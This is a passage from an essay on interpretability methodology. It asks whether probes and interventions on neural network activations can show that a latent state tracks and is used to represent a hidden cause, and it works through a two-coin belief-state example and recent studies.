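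The comparison with physics is only partly convincing. Interpretations of a network may make the same predictions for every tested intervention but different predictions for others. In the dead-end circuit, the two-step description correctly predicts the effects of swapping B₁, but someone who took it to mean that the output depends on D₁ would be wrong about what happens if D₁ alone is damaged. The pragmatic reply therefore works best if the engineer states which interventions she cares about and tests those. It is less useful if she wants to know how the network will behave after further training or on inputs nobody has tried.

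Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's learned structure contains an explanation of its behavior, and that researchers should try to match it. An explanation is faithful in this sense only if its intermediate steps correspond closely to the activations in each layer. Identical outputs are not enough, so a one-step explanation of a network that takes two steps is ruled out. But comparing a step such as "the first two inputs are equal" with a list of activation values requires a translation between them, and the choice of translation is what is in dispute.

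Ayonrinde and Jaburi's link between explanation and compression is more useful here. They think a good explanation exploits regularities, so it is shorter than the data it explains. The map in the theorem's proof fails this test because it needs a separate entry for every ordered pair of different inputs, or 12 entries for four inputs and 999,000 for a thousand. One could therefore prefer the map and algorithm with the shortest combined length. This assumes that the network's own method is simple in the language chosen for the description, and it wouldn't exclude the short rule for the dead-end circuit. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity is enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one more neuron.

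They suggest stricter causal criteria instead. An explanation should account for all of the network's states, and researchers should justify leaving a component out by showing that it has no effect. In the network that computes its answer twice, an explanation would then have to mention both copies. In the dead-end circuit, an engineer who tested D₁ separately would find that it does nothing. Such tests still don't check whether the units are the right ones, so they are most convincing if there is independent evidence for that choice of units.

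Researchers rarely state which of these assumptions they rely on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten interpretability papers. None had a section on the assumptions that would make its causal claims identifiable, though six discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole field. They recommend that researchers name their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. For an alignment search, researchers could report the accuracy with both linear and non-linear maps, on both the trained network and one with random weights, and on inputs that share no names with the training set.

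## Whether intervention can settle which sense applies

Both senses of "latent" apply when a neural network predicts data that have a hidden cause. Suppose someone picks one of two bent coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. The coin's *bias*, its long-run share of heads, is a latent variable in the statistical sense, because nobody observes it and the tosses are independent once the bias is fixed.

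A predictor sees the tosses but not the coin. After heads, heads, tails, it can compare how well each coin explains the sequence. The coin that favors heads produces it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the other coin with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability that the coin favors heads is therefore 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8, and the probability that the next toss is heads is

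0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If a network stores the 0.8 in its activations and computes its forecast from it, the 0.8 is a latent state. Researchers call it a *belief state*, meaning the probabilities of the hidden possibilities given the data so far. The causal graph is a chain:

bias → tosses → belief state → forecast.

An engineer who sets the belief state to 0.2 changes the forecast to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The coin still lands heads as often as before, because no arrow leads from the belief state to the bias. Replacing the coin affects the belief state only through new tosses. Replacing the coin that favors heads with the other one before the first toss lowers the average belief state after three tosses from 0.83 to 0.17.

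The belief state doesn't satisfy local independence for the tosses used to compute it. It is 0.8 after any sequence of two heads and one tail, and among these sequences the first two tosses have a correlation of −0.5. In this respect it resembles a principal component, which summarizes the data and doesn't cause them. But past tosses are independent of future ones given the belief state, because it contains all the information the past tosses provide about the coin.

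### Four cases

Replacing the coin tests whether a state in the network tracks the hidden cause, and setting the state tests whether the network uses the state.

| State in the network | Does replacing the coin change the state? | Does setting the state change the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| A belief about the coin that determines the forecast | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of this belief that nothing reads | Yes | No |
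| The number of tosses so far, which a badly trained network mixes into its forecast | No | Yes |
| The number of tosses so far, which nothing reads | No | No |

Only the state in the top row connects the two senses of "latent", because the network uses it and it carries information about the hidden cause. Both tests are possible here because the experimenter controls the coin and the engineer controls the network. An engineer can change a language model's activations, but usually not the causes of the text it learned from. Researchers have therefore trained networks on data from processes they understand completely.

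### Networks that track a hidden cause

Early evidence came from Othello, a board game in which players flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In 2022, researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board. They could read the position of the discs from its activations, and changing those activations changed which moves it predicted. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes later work as showing that the network first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models learned the layout of the board from moves.

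The coin is harder than Othello in that three tosses leave the bias uncertain, while a list of moves determines the board exactly. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studied this kind of uncertainty with a three-state hidden Markov model. A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The beliefs that an ideal predictor reaches after different sequences form a fractal pattern in this triangle. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol, and a linear map from its activations reproduced the pattern.

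In *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai describe a case even closer to the two coins, in which the training data come from several separate sources. For each source, they found a component of the activations that grew or shrank with the evidence for that source.

A network may also represent several hidden causes separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes, each with three states, into a single stream of symbols. Beliefs about every combination of hidden states would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each process need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and each process had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Early in training, networks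 represented the processes separately even when the processes weren't independent and separating them made predictions worse. A network's variables can therefore be simpler than the process that produced the data.

Being able to read a belief doesn't show that training created it. In the coin example, each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. The logarithm of the odds is

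(heads − tails) × ln 4,

which is a weighted sum of the tosses. A linear probe could read it from a plain list of tosses, with no network at all. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, therefore count a representation of the world as learned only if no equally simple function recovers it from the input.

Some belief states fail this kind of comparison. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on a process with four hidden states. When the symbols gave clear evidence about the hidden state, a linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.93. But the probe did nearly as well on an identical transformer with random weights, and slightly better when given just the last four symbols. The probe therefore can't show what the trained network learned, though the network may still use its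 beliefs.

All these processes are artificial. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, put a known hidden cause into ordinary-looking English. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight SAE directions arranged in a ring. From one token to the next, the direction had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea then trained a smaller "student" network on the text alone.

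A linear probe partly recovered the ideal belief about the current direction from the student's activations (R² = 0.49). It named the direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how each direction affected the writing. A second student learned from text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, and a probe of this student had an R² of only 0.41 on the original text. The two students did equally well up to the first change of direction, when knowing the ring doesn't help.

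Because Jerpelea chose the sequence of directions at random before the text existed, nothing else about the text could have produced the ring. The experiment is therefore like replacing the coin, and it is good evidence that the student's activations track the hidden cause. Jerpelea did not test whether the student uses this information. That test would require changing the student's activations.

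### Networks that use what they track

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, changed the belief state in the three-state network that the 2024 study examined. An ordinary linear probe could read the beliefs almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the probe's directions barely affected the forecasts.

The network did use its beliefs, but the probe had found the wrong directions. If the activations vary independently along different directions, the weight that a probe gives each direction is

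weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty).

An ordinary probe has a penalty of zero. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. The probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so it points almost entirely along the direction in which the activations hardly vary. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights become 0.50 and 0.10.

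Emneby and colleagues trained probes with different penalties and selected the one whose interventions worked best. That probe read the beliefs less accurately, but changing the activations along its directions moved the forecasts much as Bayes' rule predicts. The average squared error after an intervention fell from 0.21 to 0.002. Distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that work in interventions, found similar directions and worked about as well. An intervention may therefore have no effect simply because the engineer chose the wrong direction.

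The same pattern appeared when the language model Llama-2-7B was asked for people's birth years. Swapping one person's value for another's along the ordinary probe's direction did not reduce the error. With the best penalty, the swap roughly halved it. The remaining error was still large, so the direction controls only part of the model's answer.

Whether an intervention works can also depend on where in the network it is made. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models sequences from hidden Markov models and replaced the belief from one sequence with that from another. In Qwen-3-1.7B, doing this in later layers steered the predictions. In the first three layers, a probe could read the belief when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, but even replacing the whole activation had little effect. Later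 layers may have recovered the original belief from the earlier symbols, which the intervention left unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences less well, the belief was readable, but replacing activations failed to steer the predictions at all.

Further training can stop a network from using a state without removing that state. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small transformers to predict sequences with two hidden variables, then trained them to make a decision for which only one variable was relevant. To test whether the networks' decisions still depended on the irrelevant variable, they compared sequences that gave the same evidence about the relevant variable but different evidence about the irrelevant one.

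After the network was trained on example answers, probes could read the part of the second belief that affects the next symbol 98% as well as before, but its influence on the decision had fallen to 15% of the original level. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original network earned the same reward but left the influence intact. The network trained on examples still used the belief to predict the next symbol. So a network can use a state for one output but not for another, and the engineer has to specify which output she means.

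### When training recovers the hidden variables

Interventions on hidden variables can make them identifiable, as the theorems on causal representation learning show. Other theorems describe when ordinary training is enough. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, consider a network that learns to label inputs such as images. A list of hidden variables z determines each input through an unknown reversible function, and the probabilities of the labels are

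p(label | z) = softmax(W* z),

where W* is a matrix of weights and softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities. The network turns the input into an activation h(z) and computes its own scores as U h(z). If it predicts the probabilities perfectly, its scores must equal the true ones, apart from a constant added to every score. With that constant removed,

U h(z) = W* z.

The part of the activation that affects the output is therefore a linear function of the hidden variables, even if the input depends on them in a complicated way. This requires the activation to have at least as many dimensions as there are independent combinations of hidden variables in W*. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In a simulation with eight such combinations, a nonlinear encoder did better than a linear one when the activation had two, four or six dimensions, and both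 were almost perfect when it had eight or ten.

The theorem doesn't separate the hidden variables, because a linear function can mix them. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of further conditions under which they can be separated. In a model where the labels cause the hidden variables, each neuron encodes exactly one hidden variable if there are as many neurons as hidden variables, activations can't be negative, and training favors small activations. In a model where the hidden variables cause the labels, sparse coding can recover the hidden variables if only a few are nonzero at once and W* keeps different sparse combinations distinct.

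Even then, the activation can contain anything in directions that don't affect U's output, so the theorem allows states that track a hidden variable but that the network doesn't use. The theorem also assumes that the input determines the hidden variables exactly. Three tosses don't determine a coin's bias, so even a perfect predictor can recover only the belief that the evidence supports.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, prove a related result for hierarchies of concepts, with image generators as the main application. In their model, a high-level concept depends on its parts, as "bicycle" depends on how wheels, a frame and handlebars fit together. Each concept is identifiable up to a reversible change of scale, but the theorem requires sparse connections between levels, among other conditions. They justify sparsity by assuming that the true model is the simplest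 one that explains the data.

Wentworth and Lorell ask when two agents that make the same predictions must share a latent variable. Local independence alone isn't enough, because for any two observed variables, a copy of either one satisfies it. They add *redundancy*, the condition that each part of the data alone determines the latent variable. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions.

Suppose the data have two parts, and Alice's latent variable is natural. Bob makes the same predictions with a different latent variable, which also satisfies local independence. Each part alone determines Alice's variable (redundancy), so the two parts share that information. The parts are independent given Bob's variable, so his variable must contain that information and therefore determine Alice's. This guarantee requires redundancy, because Bob could use a copy of either part as his variable, and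 each copy would then have to determine Alice's.

For the two coins, guessing the bias from a single toss is right only 80% of the time, so the bias is not a natural latent over single tosses. Guessing by majority from a batch of 21 tosses is wrong only about once in a thousand times, so the bias is very nearly a natural latent over two such batches. If a network predicts ideally, its belief state after the first batch also makes the batches independent, so it must nearly determine the bias. It does so because the belief state is almost always close to 0 or 1 after 21 tosses.

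This is the best theoretical reason to expect a statistician's latent variable and a network's latent state to match. But they would match in the information they carry, not in their causal role. The bias causes the tosses, while the belief state results from them, and a copy of the belief state that the network never uses would satisfy the same conditions. Many psychological traits would also fail the redundancy condition. In the contentment survey, for example, one answer reveals the trait with only 90% accuracy.

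### Does an effect on behavior show a role?

An intervention can show that a state represents a hidden cause only if an effect on behavior shows a causal role, that role identifies a single variable, and the state's role inside the network shows what it refers to outside the network. Each of these assumptions can be false.

An effect is weak evidence of a role if the engineer checks only that the output changed, since a change along a direction the network never normally uses can also affect the output. The coin example allows a stricter test. The forecast should be

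0.2 + 0.6 × belief state,

so setting the state to 0.5 should give exactly 0.5. Setting it to 1.5 would give an impossible forecast of 1.1, and the network's response would reveal little because no sequence of tosses produces such a belief. Emneby and colleagues avoided this problem by changing beliefs only to values that are possible.

The engineer can also test how the state responds to new evidence. Changing it from 0.8 to 0.2 turns odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the first coin into odds of 4 to 1 against it, exactly as two more tails would. If the next toss is then heads, the odds should become even. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a similar account of language models, in which a prompt acts as evidence about hidden concepts and steering changes their prior probabilities. In a transformer, the engineer may have to repeat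 her change at each later position, because the network still has access to the original tosses.

We can reasonably conclude that the state has this role for the sequences tested if the forecasts have the right size, the edited activations resemble those from real sequences, and the state responds correctly to new tosses. Failed interventions, such as those with the wrong probe directions or in Qwen's early layers, are harder to interpret.

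### Does a role pick out one variable?

In the two-coin example, the engineer can't tell whether the state represents a belief about the coin or a forecast of the next toss. The forecast is always 0.2 + 0.6 × the belief, so any intervention that changes one also changes the other. Shai and colleagues note that in their experiments, too, the belief about each hidden process and the forecast of its next output determine each other.

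Adding a fair coin to the two bent coins, which land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2, helps test whether a network stores probabilities for the coins or only a forecast of the next toss. A predictor that assigns probability 1 to the fair coin forecasts heads with probability 0.5, and so does one that assigns probability 0.5 to each bent coin. If the next toss is heads, the first forecast stays at 0.5, but the second rises to 0.68. If the network stores probabilities for the coins, swapping one set for the other should therefore leave the current forecast unchanged but alter the forecast after the next toss. If the later forecast doesn't change either, the network may store only the forecast.

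The networks that Li, Zheng and colleagues trained stored beliefs that made no difference to the next symbol. After further training without strong pressure to shrink the weights, these beliefs remained between 57% and 100% as readable as before. This is unsurprising for a transformer trained on long sequences, because a distinction that is irrelevant to the next symbol may help predict a later one.

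Dai and colleagues also found that which candidates an intervention can distinguish depends on the data. When each symbol almost revealed the hidden state, replacing a simple prediction based on the last symbol steered Qwen nearly as well as replacing the ideal belief. When the symbols were noisy and the hidden state changed slowly, replacing the simple prediction had almost no effect. Replacing a statistic based on several recent symbols worked well in both settings. They conclude that the models approximate the ideal belief with such statistics instead of computing it exactly.

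An engineer who tests only data on which the candidate variables predict the same effects could choose the wrong variable even if her interventions succeed. She should therefore also test cases where the candidates predict different effects. Even then, she can only choose among the candidates she has considered, and if she allows arbitrary alignment maps, almost any algorithm can pass, by the triviality theorem.

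### Does a role inside the network show what it refers to?

Suppose a computer program replaces the coin. It counts the heads and tails so far, calculates the ideal forecast, and produces heads with that probability. Every sequence is then as likely with the program as with the two coins. For example, the program produces heads first with probability 0.5, heads again with probability 0.68, and then tails with probability 0.235, so the probability of heads, heads, tails is 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.235 = 0.08. The two coins produce this sequence with the same probability, since the average of 0.128 and 0.032 is also 0.08.

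A network trained on the program's output receives the same data as one trained on the coins, and could end up with exactly the same weights. Its belief state would then have the same effects on its forecasts. Only the network trained on the coins has a belief state that tracks a coin's bias, since there is no such bias behind the program's output, but no intervention on the networks could reveal this difference.

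An intervention on the source could settle which sense applies. If an experimenter places the first coin heads up by hand, the chance that the next toss is heads remains 50%, because she hasn't changed the coin's bias. If she enters a false head into the program's record, the chance rises to 68%. The same test distinguished a hidden trait from one answer influencing another in the contentment survey.

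Even when the coin is real, its bias affects the network only through the tosses, so the state might refer only to the number of heads and tails. The case that it refers to the bias is stronger if different kinds of evidence change the same state. Suppose the network also receives photographs of the coins, and a photograph of the first coin has the same effect on the state as a run of heads. This would rule out the simplest alternative, that the state refers only to the count, because the count doesn't explain the photograph's effect and the coin, as a shared cause, does. Whether that is enough for reference is a philosophical question.

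The state can also refer to the coin and still be wrong about it. Of all sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, 20% come from the coin that favors tails. If the network's belief is about the coin, it is misleading in those cases. Borsboom and colleagues used this kind of error to defend realism about psychological traits. Here, the experimenter can check for it by looking at the coin.

### Decoding, intervening and checking transport

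One practical proposal is to accept something as a latent state only if an engineer can decode it from the activations, change the output by intervening on it, and *transport* the intervention, meaning that the same change has the same effect in new contexts. If the change works in only one context, the network may be recomputing the value differently each time instead of storing it in a form that later layers can reuse.

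In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant of Othello, for example, trapped discs disappear instead of changing color. They trained probes to read the board in the standard game, then used the probes' directions to change the network's representation of the board in the variant. This altered the predicted moves nearly as well as using directions learned from the variant itself, even though the two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. The network therefore seems to represent the board in much the same way under both sets of rules. They changed all eight layers at once, so the result doesn't show where the network stores the board.

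Another experiment shows why a failure to transport is ambiguous. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on standard Othello and on the same game with its move symbols scrambled. The directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03, but the best rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Applying a single rotation to the activations from a standard game let the network predict the corresponding scrambled moves almost perfectly at nearly every layer. Without the rotation, its predictions were worse than random guesses. Testing only the original directions would therefore have wrongly suggested that the two versions shared no representation.

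However, the test is much weaker if she can use a different rotation for every context, for the same reason that tests with flexible alignment maps are weak. It is more convincing if she learns a single rotation from some games and then tests it on others. She should also check for side effects. *Stories in Space* (2026) studied a language model's beliefs about the emotions in stories and found that steering toward sadness also changed the belief in anger. Such an effect might transport perfectly to new stories and still not be specific to sadness.

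Transport is most useful against explanations that depend on a particular set of inputs, such as memorized names. Joshi and colleagues mention circuits that seemed to explain a behavior on test data but proved brittle when the data changed. Transport is less useful when two candidates always vary together. In the two-coin example, the belief and the forecast would both pass in every context. A network trained on the program without a coin would also pass all three tests.

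A better test would therefore also vary the source of the data. An experimenter could assign the hidden cause at random, as Jerpelea did, and check the effects of changing the state against exact predictions, as Emneby and colleagues did. She could then repeat both steps in contexts where the rival candidates predict different effects, such as sequences that include a fair coin. She can do this when she controls the process that produces the data. For a language model, she can vary what a prompt says about someone's mood, but not the moods of the millions of people who wrote the training text.
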